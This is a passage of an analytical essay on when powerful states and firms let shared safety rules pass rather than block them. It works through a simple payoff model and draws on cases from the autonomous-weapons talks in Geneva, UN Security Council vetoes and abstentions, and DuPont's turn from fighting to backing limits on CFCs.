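# Whether dominant AI developers and states will decline to block shared safety constraints

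## Blocking, abstaining and when each pays

A shared safety constraint is a safety rule or commitment meant to bind several competing AI developers or states. It can be a treaty, a statute, a code of practice or a joint pledge. Some developers and states are dominant actors, meaning that their opposition, or merely their absence, could stop such a constraint or make it ineffective. Whether a constraint is adopted depends partly on how these few use that power, and its survival depends on their keeping to their decision once competition makes that harder.

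The choice between blocking and abstaining came up in Geneva in November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. States had been discussing lethal autonomous weapons there for more than a decade. Once a person activates such a weapon, it selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a decision passes only if no participant formally objects. Any single country can therefore block an agreement, as WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* points out. Most states wanted a binding treaty, but the United States and Russia opposed one. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international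 'killer robots' pact*, some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" in the draft mandate, and the conference settled on a weaker verb. The text then passed. It gives a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports.

Either the United States or Russia could have blocked the mandate, but neither did. They may have chosen to let other states continue towards a rule they dislike, or the change of verb may have already given them what they wanted, leaving nothing worth blocking. The outcome in Geneva is consistent with both explanations.

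### From support to undermining

Supporting a constraint means arguing for it, voting for it or signing it. Abstaining means neither supporting nor blocking it, so that it can pass. Standing aside means putting disagreement on record but still letting the decision through. Blocking means using a formal veto or informal power to stop a constraint from being adopted. Undermining means weakening a constraint by another route, such as a different legislature, a delay, election spending or non-compliance. An actor can undermine a constraint after doing any of the other four, including supporting it.

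In *The Myth of Effective Veto Power under the Rule of Consensus*, the political scientist Eva Krick (2017) examines bodies that decide without voting, where a proposal passes if nobody openly opposes it. Support for such a decision can range "from enthusiasm to abstaining from obstruction", a phrase Krick quotes from the political scientist Johan Olsen. People stay silent because they agree, are too weak to object, want to save face, or do not care much about the matter. Krick adds that participants can hide behind a joint decision and feel less committed to it than if they had voted for it. An abstention is therefore rather weak evidence of what the abstainer will do later.

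Letting a rule pass is also different from joining it. A state can allow a treaty text through and never ratify it, and a company can keep quiet about a code of practice and then decline to sign. Such an actor is a holdout, one that stays outside a constraint others have adopted. A holdout benefits from whatever safety the others' compliance produces without the burden of complying. When a small state holds out, there is no further effect. But if a dominant actor stays out, the others may decide that their own restraint is pointless, and then holding out works as a block, regardless of what the actor said when the text was adopted.

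### Formal and informal power to block

A formal veto is a recognised procedural power to stop a decision, and its effect depends on the rules around it. In the UN Security Council, a permanent member's negative vote blocks a resolution, while its abstention counts as a concurring vote (Security Council Report, 2015). Under a consensus rule, every participant has the same veto on paper, but Krick argues that few can use it because lone opponents face isolation and pressure. She cites research on the World Trade Organization which found that arguably only large members can withstand this for long. A participant who vetoes after everyone else has settled attracts contempt and loses goodwill in the next negotiation.

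Many vetoes are also weaker than they look. Most only postpone a decision, because the issue returns to the agenda. If a body can fall back on a majority vote, a single objector cannot block the decision. Krick gives the example of David Cameron, who as British prime minister threatened in June 2014 to veto the European Council's choice of a president for the European Commission. The leaders held a vote, only Hungary's Viktor Orbán sided with Cameron, and the candidate won. Cameron may still have gained something at home from being seen to fight.

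Informal blocking power needs no procedure. A company with a large market share can make a technical standard irrelevant by building its products differently. It can also lobby legislators or threaten to move. In 2009, Noranda Aluminum lobbied against a US House bill to cap carbon emissions and let firms trade permits, and publicly threatened to relocate to Mexico. A state can refuse to take part. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence, treats the United States and China as the actors whose participation is key to any AI agreement, and makes them the first members of its governing council. Neither country can legally veto an agreement among other states, but either could, by staying out, leave much of the most advanced AI development uncovered.

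A formal objection under a consensus rule is certain to stop a text, while informal power, such as a lobbying campaign, only makes a bill more likely to fail.

### The decision

Suppose a dominant actor faces one proposed rule, once, and can certainly block it. Set the value of having no rule at 0. If the rule passes, the actor gains a safety benefit *b*, the value it places on the reduced danger. It also suffers a competitive loss *c*, the value of the sales, speed or military advantage it gives up. Letting the rule pass is therefore worth *b* − *c*.

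Blocking costs *k*, in money, reputation and goodwill. A block may not end the matter, however. With probability *r* a substitute rule follows, whose net value to the actor is *n*, and *n* is negative if the substitute is worse for the actor than no rule. Blocking is worth *rn* − *k* on average, so the actor declines to block when

*b* − *c* ≥ *rn* − *k*.

With *b* = 4, *c* = 10 and *k* = 3, in arbitrary units, the rule would leave the actor 6 units worse off than no rule. If a block ends the matter, *r* is 0, and the actor blocks because blocking yields −3 and letting the rule pass yields −6.

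Now suppose that half the time a block leads to a substitute worth −10 to the actor, such as a harsher statute from another legislature. Blocking then yields 0.5 × (−10) − 3 = −8, which is worse than the −6 from abstaining, so the actor abstains even though it likes the rule no better than before. With these numbers, abstaining is the better choice whenever *r*, the probability of the substitute, is above 0.3.

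A lower competitive cost can also lead the actor to abstain. If the rule in the case without a substitute also binds the actor's rivals, the actor loses less business to them, and *c* might fall to 5. Letting the rule pass would then be worth −1, against −3 for blocking, so the actor would again abstain, though it would still prefer no rule at all.

Substitutes can instead make blocking more attractive by improving an actor's outside option, which is what it can do or obtain if the forum at hand reaches no agreement. If a block led half the time to a milder rule worth +4 to the actor, perhaps in a forum where it writes most of the terms, blocking the original rule would yield −1 instead of −3.

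There is decent evidence that firms reason about rivals in this way. *The Enemy of My Enemy* (Kennard, 2020), a study of American climate policy, models two firms that lobby a regulator and then compete for customers. Regulation raises both firms' costs, but less for the firm with newer equipment or cleaner energy. If the gap is wide enough, that firm gains more in market share than it loses in costs, so it lobbies for the rule. Kennard found that firms whose competitors expected high costs from the 2009 carbon bill were significantly more likely to lobby for it. Alcoa, which had long-term contracts for hydroelectric power, backed the bill, while Noranda, which relied on coal, fought it. This evidence concerns rules that burden rivals *more*. That is a stronger condition than in the example above, where a rule that binds everyone only removes part of the disadvantage.

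The inequality includes several reasons for an actor not to block a rule. Blocking may harm the actor (*k*) by isolating it or attracting blame. The actor may fear the substitute rule that would follow. It may accept a limit because the same limit holds its rivals back, which lowers *c*. It may also believe in the danger, which raises *b*. In the first version of the example, a rise in *b* from 4 to 7 would make the actor indifferent between blocking and letting the rule pass, without any outside pressure. The calculation leaves out reciprocity, where an actor lets a rule pass so that others will accept limits later, because that needs more than one round. It also leaves out the pressure of a race.

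### When letting a rule pass counts as restraint

Letting a rule pass shows restraint only if the actor could have stopped it and the rule costs it something. An actor that could not have stopped the rule has shown weakness, and one that loses nothing by it has shown indifference. Four questions follow for any particular case:

1. Could the actor have blocked the constraint?
2. Would the constraint have cost it anything?
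3. What did the actor do?
4. Did its restraint last?

The answer to the first question is often "probably". Suppose that in the original example, with no substitute in view, a lobbying campaign costs 3 whether or not it succeeds. If it succeeds half the time, fighting yields 0.5 × (−6) − 3 = −6, the same as giving in. At lower odds, the actor does better by giving in. A company that stays silent for this reason may describe its silence as responsible conduct, and outsiders couldn't tell the difference from the silence alone.

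The best guide to the second question is an argument about treaties from the 1990s. High compliance may mean that most treaties ask for only modest departures from what states would have done anyway. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made this point in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They were responding to scholars who had observed in the early 1990s that states mostly comply with their international agreements, with little enforcement, and had concluded that enforcement matters less than people had assumed. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom objected that states choose which treaties to sign. They compared the scholars' conclusion to that of a school board member who hears few wrong notes at concerts in a district that has cut rehearsals, and decides that rehearsals are useless, although the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

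Their remedy was to measure the depth of cooperation, which is how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what they would have done, so researchers have to estimate it from the situation when the agreement was signed or from the trend beforehand. Both estimates are crude, as Downs and colleagues admit, but they are still much better than counting signatures. For an AI developer, depth is how far a rule demands tests, delays or disclosures beyond what the company already does. If it demands nothing more, *c* is close to zero and we can't infer from the company's acquiescence how it would treat a demanding rule.

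An actor can also fail this part of the test by supporting a rule because it profits from it. Kennard describes how Xcel Energy, Colorado's largest electricity provider, opposed a renewable energy standard that voters approved in 2004. Xcel then found that the standard hurt competitors with older gas plants far more than it hurt Xcel. It gained market share, and in 2007 it joined the campaign for a stricter standard. Such support is useful to anyone who wants rules to pass, but it would be odd to call it restraint.

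Any party could have blocked the Geneva mandate, but so far it requires a military power to give up very little. It commits the parties to two more years of work on a text whose legal status remains open.

The fourth question matters because an actor may abstain while already planning to undermine the rule. The actor in the earlier example gets −6 if it complies and −3 if it blocks. If it could instead let the rule pass and then, at a loss of 2, use delays and exemptions to remove both the benefit and the burden, it would get −2. That is the best of the three outcomes, and for the first few months it looks like restraint. Even an actor that intends to comply may change its mind, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating as an agreement gets more demanding. In a tariff model that Downs and colleagues worked through, two periods of retaliation are enough to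 protect a 5 per cent cut, but no amount of retaliation protects a cut much above 37 per cent.

### Why outsiders rarely see a block

A veto threat can stop a proposal before anyone tables it, so a count of formal objections will miss those cases. Security Council Report (2026) notes that decisions the Council never takes, because of a veto or the threat of one, also shape global security. Gifkins (2021) makes the related point in *Beyond the Veto* that the Council's formal rules offer little insight into how its members negotiate from day to day.

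Partial blocks are even harder to classify. In Geneva somebody objected to "negotiate", a softer word replaced it, and every party then let the text through. The objectors partly blocked and partly abstained, and the public accounts do not settle who did how much of each. Before the conference, a campaigner quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) blamed years of stalemate on "some states weaponizing" the consensus rule. Afterwards, advocacy groups complained of obstruction largely by Russia, according to WFTV, while activists also accused the United States of blocking stronger language. These accusations come from people who wanted a treaty and may well be right, but they are not a record of the negotiations.

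Outsiders also can't see most of the quantities in the inequality. Only the company knows what a rule would cost it, and it has a motive to exaggerate *c* while legislators are drafting the rule and to emphasize its concern for safety once the rule has passed. Its public statements are therefore weak evidence on their own. Changes to a draft after a private meeting, money spent against the same rule in another forum, and conduct after the rule takes effect are harder to fake.

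## Security Council members that abstain instead of vetoing

The United Nations Security Council can impose sanctions and authorise wars. Five of its fifteen members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) hold permanent seats with a veto, while the other ten serve two-year terms and cannot block a resolution alone. The Council takes its formal votes on the record and members usually explain them, so there are eighty years of evidence on when a powerful state lets through a measure it dislikes.

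### How an abstention stopped counting as a veto

The great powers demanded the veto as a condition of joining the UN. Its predecessor, the League of Nations, had faltered without the United States as a member. At the UN's founding conference in San Francisco in 1945, the American senator Tom Connally told sceptical delegates that defeating the veto would mean tearing up the Charter, then tore up his copy of the draft, as Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) recounts.

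The veto comes from Article 27(3) of the UN Charter, which requires nine affirmative votes for a decision on any substantive matter, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". Read literally, this requires all five to vote yes, so an abstention would defeat a draft just as a vote against it would. Sievers and Daws (2020) note in *Voting on resolution 2504 (2020), on Syrian humanitarian access* that the future permanent members gave this impression at San Francisco, although in private they were still debating what effect a voluntary abstention should have.

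Within about two years, the Council's practice established that an abstention was not a veto. On 29 April 1946 the Soviet representative, who disliked a draft resolution on Spain, abstained so that it could pass, noting that his negative vote would make its adoption impossible. In August 1947 the British representative abstained on Indonesia and asked the Council not to treat this as a veto. The Council's Syrian president replied that the Council had long accepted that an abstention was not a veto, and no member challenged him. By the end of 1948 China, France and the United States had each abstained on a resolution that passed. The International Court of Justice accepted the practice in its 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia. It reasoned that abstaining does not signify an objection, since a permanent member that wants to prevent adoption "has only to cast a negative vote".

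By abstaining, a permanent member can distance itself from a resolution and still let it pass. A resolution can even pass without the support of any permanent member. In December 1973, four of them abstained on a resolution about a proposed Middle East peace conference and China did not take part, but it passed with the votes of the ten non-permanent members.

An abstention, however, lets a draft pass only if nine other members vote for it, so seven abstentions defeat a draft without any veto. In October 2026 Russia proposed a simple extension of the UN mission in Western Sahara. Three members voted for it, eleven abstained and the United States voted against. Fakti.bg's *Russia and the US blocked each others resolutions on Western Sahara* explains that the American vote did not count as a veto because the draft had fallen short anyway.

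### Darfur, 2005

In March 2005 the Council considered referring the Darfur region of Sudan to the International Criminal Court, a permanent court in The Hague that tries genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. According to Leopold's *UN Council refers Darfur crimes to Hague tribunal*, the Bush administration opposed the court, arguing that it could be used for politically motivated prosecutions of Americans, and had threatened a veto. On 31 March the United States abstained instead, and the referral passed by 11 votes to none, with Algeria, Brazil and China also abstaining (United Nations, *Security Council Refers Situation in Darfur, Sudan, to Prosecutor*, 2005). It was the Council's first referral to the court.

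According to the official United Nations record of the meeting, the United States said it would have preferred a hybrid tribunal in Africa. It still rejected the idea that the court could try nationals of states that had not joined its founding treaty, the Rome Statute. But it decided not to oppose the text because it wanted the international community to "speak with one voice" on accountability.

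Gifkins writes that by then the United States had used the threat of a veto to add an exemption from prosecution for people from non-member states other than Sudan. The resolution also obliged only Sudan and the other parties to the conflict to cooperate with the court. Countries such as the United States therefore probably had to do nothing, according to Opinio Juris' *Security Council Resolution Referring the Darfur Situation to the ICC* (2005).

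The United States could have blocked the referral. After the concessions, letting it pass did the United States little harm beyond setting a precedent. *United Nations Security Council Votes to Refer Darfur Crimes* (Dworkin, 2005) points out that the precedent mattered to an administration reluctant to do anything that might legitimise the court. A veto would also have been embarrassing, because six months earlier the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, had called the killings in Darfur genocide. The abstention therefore showed restraint, but less than the vote alone suggests. That restraint lasted, and in February 2011 the United States voted for a second referral, of Libya, in a text with a similar exemption.

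### Libya, 2011

A few weeks after that referral, Muammar Gaddafi's forces were advancing on the rebel city of Benghazi. On 17 March 2011 the Council imposed a no-fly zone over Libya and authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians. Ten members voted in favour, one more than the minimum, and none voted against. Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Approves ‘No-Fly Zone’ over Libya, Authorizing ‘All Necessary Measures’* (2011).

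China's ambassador, Li Baodong, complained that many questions about the plan "failed to be clarified or answered" (Rediff, 2011). Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, likewise objected that nobody had explained who would enforce the no-fly zone or what limits the use of force would have. The text did set one firm limit by excluding an occupation force, and it called on Arab League states to cooperate in the operation (UN News, *Security Council authorizes ‘all necessary measures’ to protect civilians in Libya*). The League had itself asked for a no-fly zone, so a veto would have set Russia and China against Libya's neighbours as well as the West.

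Abstaining on the Libya resolution had worse consequences for Russia and China than its text implied. The NATO-led air campaign continued until rebels overthrew and killed Gaddafi in October 2011, and both governments complained that a mandate to protect civilians had been used for regime change. On 4 October they vetoed a draft on Syria, and Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, told the Council that it could not consider Syria apart from the Libyan experience. Security Council Report counts 18 Syria drafts vetoed since 2011, all by Russia and 10 of them also by China.

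It is hard to say how much of this was due to Libya. Syria was a Russian ally that hosted a Russian naval base, so Moscow might well have protected it anyway, and Libya gave it a respectable reason to do so. Russia and China also continued to abstain on some resolutions, including the United Nations' *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2026), which passed with 13 votes in favour. Some of China's abstentions in the past decade are poor evidence of restraint, though, because Russia vetoed the same drafts on North Korea, Mali and Yemen, so China had no need to block them.

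Still, abstaining on Libya carried a risk that the Darfur text had largely removed. Russia and China let open-ended wording pass, and the states that carried out the resolution then decided how much it would harm Russian and Chinese interests. An expiry date reduces this risk. In January 2020 Russia and China abstained on a resolution that let aid convoys cross into Syria for six more months. Because the permission needed regular renewal, Russia was able to veto renewal drafts in July 2022 and July 2023.

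### When a superpower can act alone

A veto-holder may also abstain because it expects the action to go ahead without the Council. The political scientist Erik Voeten modelled this in *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (2001). In his model, a superpower can act alone or with allies. The other permanent members can withhold the Council's approval but cannot stop the superpower, so they accept measures they would otherwise veto.

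A simplified example with invented numbers shows how. The possible responses to a crisis lie on a line, with the status quo at 0. The veto-holder prefers a mild response, at 2, and the superpower prefers a drastic one, at 10. Each one's payoff falls by one unit for every unit of distance between the outcome and the response it prefers.

Suppose first that nobody can act without the Council. The status quo is 2 away from the veto-holder's preferred outcome, so the veto-holder accepts any text between 0 and 4 and vetoes anything beyond. The superpower can get at most 4.

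If the superpower can act alone, it gets an outcome of 10 but loses 3 in money, lives and goodwill. Its threat to do so is credible because it would lose 10 under the status quo and 6 with a text at 4. The superpower prefers any text above 7 to acting alone. The veto-holder loses 8 if the superpower acts alone, so it prefers any text below 10. Both sides therefore prefer any text from 7 to 10 to unilateral action, except that the superpower is indifferent at 7 and the veto-holder at 10. In the decision inequality, a block now leads with certainty to a bad substitute.

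The text's position in that range depends on who controls the drafting. At 7, the veto-holder loses 5 units, compared with 2 under the status quo, but it still has good reason to abstain.

Voeten also considers what happens when states are uncertain about the outside option. Suppose the veto-holder does not know whether acting alone would cost the superpower 3 or 12. At 12 the superpower would rather live with the status quo, so its threat is a bluff. If the veto-holder puts the probability of the lower cost at *p*, and the draft itself gives nothing away, a veto costs it 8*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 6*p*, on average. A text at *x* costs it *x* − 2. It therefore accepts the text only if

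*x* ≤ 4 + 6*p*.

The veto-holder accepts any text up to 10 if it is certain that the threat is real, but only up to 4 if it is certain that the threat is a bluff. At *p* = 0.75 it accepts at most 8.5, so its doubt gets it a more favourable text. Below *p* = 0.5 it refuses any text at 7 or above. Uncertainty can therefore lead to a veto, after which a superpower that really would lose little by acting alone does so, although both sides would have been better off with a text at 8. Uncertainty also gives a bluffing superpower a strong reason to sound determined, which makes its statements less informative than its troop movements.

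The example leaves out the value of the Council's approval. In April 2026 Russia and China vetoed a Bahraini draft, backed by the United States, on protecting shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran had effectively blockaded. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, later told the General Assembly that resolutions "must not provide a veneer of legitimacy for unauthorised military operations", according to the United Nations' *UN / Strait of Hormuz Veto*. A government that thinks this way may prefer an unauthorised operation to an authorised one. If the veto-holder loses more than 3 units by giving its approval, the highest text it accepts drops below 7, and no bargain is possible even when all sides have full information.

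The historical evidence for the model is mixed. In 1999 NATO went to war over Kosovo without authorisation because it expected a Russian veto and possibly a Chinese one. In 2003 Russia and France threatened to veto a resolution authorising force against Iraq, and the United States invaded without it. In both cases the intervening states could obviously act without the Council, but this did not persuade the veto-holders to abstain. Libya seems to fit the model better, but it is unclear whether the intervening states would have acted without a mandate.

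Some outside options are also too weak to deter a veto. In September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to keep UN experts monitoring the sanctions on Iran (Lederer 2026, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*). The US ambassador, Mike Waltz, then announced that Washington would form its own panel and invite other countries, but did not say how it would work (JNS, *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel*). Such a panel would lack a UN mandate, so Russia and China probably lost little by their veto.

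### The hidden veto

The Gulf states wanted Bahrain's draft resolution on the Strait of Hormuz to permit the use of force, but the drafters removed that provision before the vote (Agence France-Presse, *Russia, China veto UN resolution on reopening Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution* (Lederer and Amiri, 2026) reports that they weakened the text repeatedly in the hope that Russia and China would abstain. Both countries vetoed it, and the resolution failed with 11 votes in favour, two against and two abstentions. Had Russia and China abstained, the voting record would have looked like restraint, even though the drafters had already removed the provision the Gulf states cared about most for fear of a veto.

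Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* calls this a "hidden" or "pocket" veto, a term that also covers drafts that never reach a vote. Anecdotes provide some evidence of explicit threats, but implicit threats are harder to establish, and the people present may disagree about whether anyone made one.

Gifkins finds that veto threats rarely block a whole resolution and more often remove provisions from it. In 2019 the United States threatened to veto a text on women, peace and security until the drafters removed a section on reproductive health care for survivors of sexual violence, although earlier resolutions had included one. Permanent members can also keep a subject off the agenda. The veto does not formally apply to agenda decisions, but the Council only occasionally adds an item that a permanent member opposes. The United States and Britain resisted a discussion of Darfur in late 2003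 and early 2004 because they feared it would harm separate peace talks in Sudan. Before abstaining in 2005, the United States had thus spent more than a year first helping to delay the subject and then negotiating a weaker text.

The selection of a Secretary-General is one of the few times possible vetoes become visible before the Security Council formally votes. The Council first holds informal polls in which the permanent members use ballots of a different colour, so everyone learns whether a candidate faces a veto but not from whom. In a November 2026 poll, the frontrunner, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, again drew two objections from permanent members, while objections to the Emirati candidate, Lana Nusseibeh, fell from three to one, according to The Times of Israel's *Emirati UN chief candidate Nusseibeh said to draw just one objection* (2026).

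Tallies of formal vetoes can also mislead in the other direction. Security Council Report's *The Veto* (2024) observes that sponsors sometimes force a vote on a doomed draft to put each member's position on record. A rise in vetoes may be partly due to sponsors becoming more willing to force votes they expect to lose.

### Promises not to veto

Since 2001, several groups have tried to make veto restraint a norm, at least for mass atrocities. That year, a commission set up by Canada proposed that permanent members not veto humanitarian interventions unless their "vital state interests" were at stake. World leaders left veto restraint out of their 2005 summit declaration, reportedly under pressure from China, Russia and the United States. In 2012, five small states drafted a General Assembly resolution calling for restraint, but withdrew it after strong opposition from the permanent members,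 which have no veto in the Assembly but had enough informal power to stop the resolution.

Two voluntary pledges followed in 2015. France and Mexico proposed that the permanent members collectively agree not to use the veto in cases of mass atrocity, and 107 states support the idea. The Accountability, Coherence and Transparency (ACT) group, now 27 small and medium-sized states, wrote a code of conduct open to every country. Its signatories promise not to vote against "credible" drafts that would prevent or end genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. Britain made the word "credible" a condition for joining. The code has the support of 130 member states, plus the Holy See and Palestine.

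General Assembly resolution 76/262 requires the Assembly to debate a situation within ten working days after a permanent member casts a veto on it, unless the Assembly is already meeting in an emergency session on that situation. The resolution does not restrict the veto itself. Liechtenstein led the effort to pass it, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote in April 2022, with eighty-three states as sponsors.

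The permanent members' support closely follows their voting habits. The table combines the veto tallies through 7 April 2026 in *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) with the support that Security Council Report lists.

| Permanent member | Vetoes since 1946 | Vetoes since 1990 | French-Mexican initiative | ACT code | Co-sponsored 76/262 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia (including the Soviet Union) | 156 | 42 | No | No | No |
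| United States | 94 | 27 | No | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| China | 22 | 19 | No | No | No |
| France | 18 | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

France and Britain last cast a veto in December 1989, a quarter of a century before the pledges existed, so the pledges changed little for them. The three members that still use the veto have joined neither pledge. The United States co-sponsored the debate rule, but it probably gave up little by doing so. Russia had just invaded Ukraine and vetoed a draft resolution about it, and the General Assembly already discussed Israel and Palestine, the subject of many American vetoes, in a standing emergency session.

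The number of vetoes has risen since the pledges. From 1990 to 2014, permanent members blocked 30 drafts, or 1.2 a year. From 2015 to 2024 they blocked 37, or 3.7 a year, and the seven in 2024 were the most since 1986. They blocked at least three more in 2026, on Hormuz, the Iran sanctions experts and Western Sahara. Wars in Syria, Ukraine and Gaza account for much of the increase, and nobody knows how many vetoes there would have been without the pledges. But there is little sign that the pledges have restrained the members who use the veto.

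The Assembly had held 15 debates under resolution 76/262 before it met on the Western Sahara veto on 10 November 2026, according to allAfrica's *L'Assemblée générale se réunit mardi pour discuter du recours au veto*. The debates are meant to make a veto politically harder to cast, but they end in a factual report with no decision or recommendation. Up to the end of 2025, every member that cast a veto spoke at the debate that followed, although the rule does not require it. In the week of the Western Sahara vote, Russia's deputy ambassador, Anna Evstigneeva, rejected attempts to portray the veto as a defect and called it a guarantee against new global threats, according to РАПСИ's *Вето в СБ выступает механизмом учета позиций сторон* (2026). Because only formal vetoes trigger a debate, the rule could also encourage members to rely on private threats instead, but the secrecy of those threats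 makes this almost impossible to test.

Some states want to revive the part of Article 27(3) that requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully. In March 2026 Liechtenstein and 13 other countries circulated a draft Assembly resolution that would define "party to a dispute". The Assembly cannot bind the Council's members, and even if they complied fully, permanent members could still veto the Council's strongest measures, sanctions and the use of force, because the clause does not cover them.

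## DuPont and the limits on ozone-depleting chemicals

A large company can resist a treaty by lobbying governments and disputing the evidence, even though it has no vote. DuPont, an American chemical company, resisted limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for about a decade, then backed the treaty that led to the phase-out of these chemicals. Manufacturers used CFCs to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays, make insulating foam and clean electronics. Once released, CFCs rise to the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields the Earth's surface from harmful ultraviolet radiation.

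DuPont was the world's largest producer of CFCs. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that in the mid-1970s it had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. The CFC market was worth $2.7 billion a year (*Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*, Los Angeles Times), but CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue. The company therefore had a lot of influence over the outcome and relatively little to lose.

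### From opposition to a phase-out

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs were destroying ozone. DuPont promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat. It helped pay for that research, asked legislators to wait two or three years for the results, and warned that CFC-related industries employed more than 200,000 Americans. Consumers turned against CFC sprays anyway, and the United States banned them for non-essential uses in 1978. European governments rejected the American approach, so European producers kept selling CFCs for aerosols. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont and other American producers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the global market.

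When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed broader limits in 1980, DuPont helped organise a lobby group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to resist them. Pressure for regulation eased after the National Academy of Sciences lowered its forecasts of ozone loss in 1982 and 1983, and DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes.

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The following June, two DuPont scientists began modelling the effects of rising CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. In September 1986 the Alliance endorsed limits, and DuPont followed. DuPont said in its position statement that it still saw no immediate hazard from current emissions, but had concluded that scientists could not specify a safe rate of growth. It supported a worldwide limit under a UN treaty and estimated that,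 with the right incentives, substitutes could be available in large quantities in about five years.

Governments signed that treaty, the Montreal Protocol, on 16 September 1987. It required richer countries to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. In early March 1988 DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs altogether. Later that month the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists, reported that ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent. DuPont announced a complete phase-out three weeks after its refusal, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. It gave no date at first but later committed to finishing by the end of the century, by which time the treaty required only a 50 per cent cut.

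### Why DuPont changed its position

DuPont said it had followed the science, and an executive told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the 1988 decision. The timing supports this account, since DuPont reversed its position within days of the panel's report. The science is a weaker explanation for the company's shift in 1986. Researchers still disagreed about what had caused the Antarctic hole, and DuPont itself denied any immediate danger, though its own modelling did give it a reason to limit growth. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont had in effect chosen substitutes in 1986 and that the 1988 announcement only accelerated the change. The company also knew that the panel's findings would bring stricter rules sooner.

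Fear of American regulation better explains DuPont's position in 1986. EPA officials were saying publicly that only an immediate 85 per cent cut in production would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. Joseph Steed, DuPont's environmental manager for CFCs, and the Alliance's director both believed that strict domestic rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. DuPont knew from the aerosol ban how much business it could lose under a rule that did not bind Europeans. If it had blocked a treaty, it would probably have faced domestic rules that were worse for it. DuPont may also have feared lawsuits over skin cancer, but Maxwell and Briscoe, who had help from DuPont officials, do not list this among the company's motives.

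The third possible motive is profit. CFC-11 and CFC-12, the most widely used CFCs, had earned little since the late 1970s, and DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. Michael Parr, a DuPont manager quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, later said that the industry makes its money when a product is new and again when it is about to disappear. Smith (1998) notes in *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* that the CFC patents had run out in the 1940s, although some observers have cited expiring patents as a motive. Maxwell and Briscoe describe DuPont's progress on substitutes as limited, though European producers suspected a secret breakthrough.

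Profit alone does not explain the timing either, because DuPont had identified possible substitutes by the late 1970s but spent those years opposing the regulation that would have created a market for them. Customers would not pay for substitutes while CFCs were cheap and legal. By 1986, regulation looked likely whatever DuPont did. The threat of domestic rules most plausibly determined when the company changed its position, and the prospect of selling substitutes made an international limit an attractive alternative to them.

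It is unclear whether DuPont could have blocked the treaty. The administration had been sympathetic to its lobbying in the early 1980s, but an expensive campaign had failed to save CFC aerosols. DuPont could probably have delayed or weakened the limits, but it lacked the veto that a permanent member of the Security Council has.

### Raising rivals' costs

A dominant firm can gain from a rule that burdens its competitors more than itself, as the lobbying over the 2009 carbon bill suggested. Economists call this raising rivals' costs, and critics accuse AI companies that ask for regulation of doing the same. An example with invented numbers shows how a firm can profit from a ban on its own product.

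Suppose a large firm sells 100 units of CFCs a year at 1.00 each. Each unit costs 0.95 to make, so the firm earns 5 a year. A small rival with the same price and unit cost sells 20 units and earns 1. The large firm could also make a substitute for 4 a unit, plus 50 a year for a new plant, but it would need to charge about 6 a unit. Nobody would buy the substitute at that price while CFCs sell for 1.00.

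If governments ban CFCs, some customers do without either chemical, but the large firm still sells 40 units of the substitute at 6 each. It earns 40 × (6 − 4) − 50 = 30, six times its earlier profit. The small rival has less expertise and could not make the substitute for less than 7 a unit, so it leaves the market. The competitive loss *c* in the decision inequality is now negative for the large firm, so it would want the ban even if it cared nothing about ozone.

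The ban has to cover foreign producers too, or some of them will keep selling the old chemical to the large firm's customers. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont's support for the treaty depended on assurances that the terms would not give European producers a competitive advantage. They count the large chemical companies as joint winners and small producers, especially in developing countries, as the main losers.

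Several developments reduced DuPont's gains from the limits. Electronics firms switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning their circuit boards instead of waiting for a new chemical. In 1990 Congress taxed the windfall profits from scarce CFCs and restricted HCFCs, a group of substitutes that did less damage to ozone. DuPont had hoped HCFCs would meet up to 40 per cent of future demand for CFCs.

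### Treaty terms that made staying out costly

A country that stayed outside the treaty would still benefit from a thicker ozone layer and could also attract the production that members gave up, a shift economists call "leakage". The treaty's original text, reprinted in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), dealt with the problem through several connected terms.

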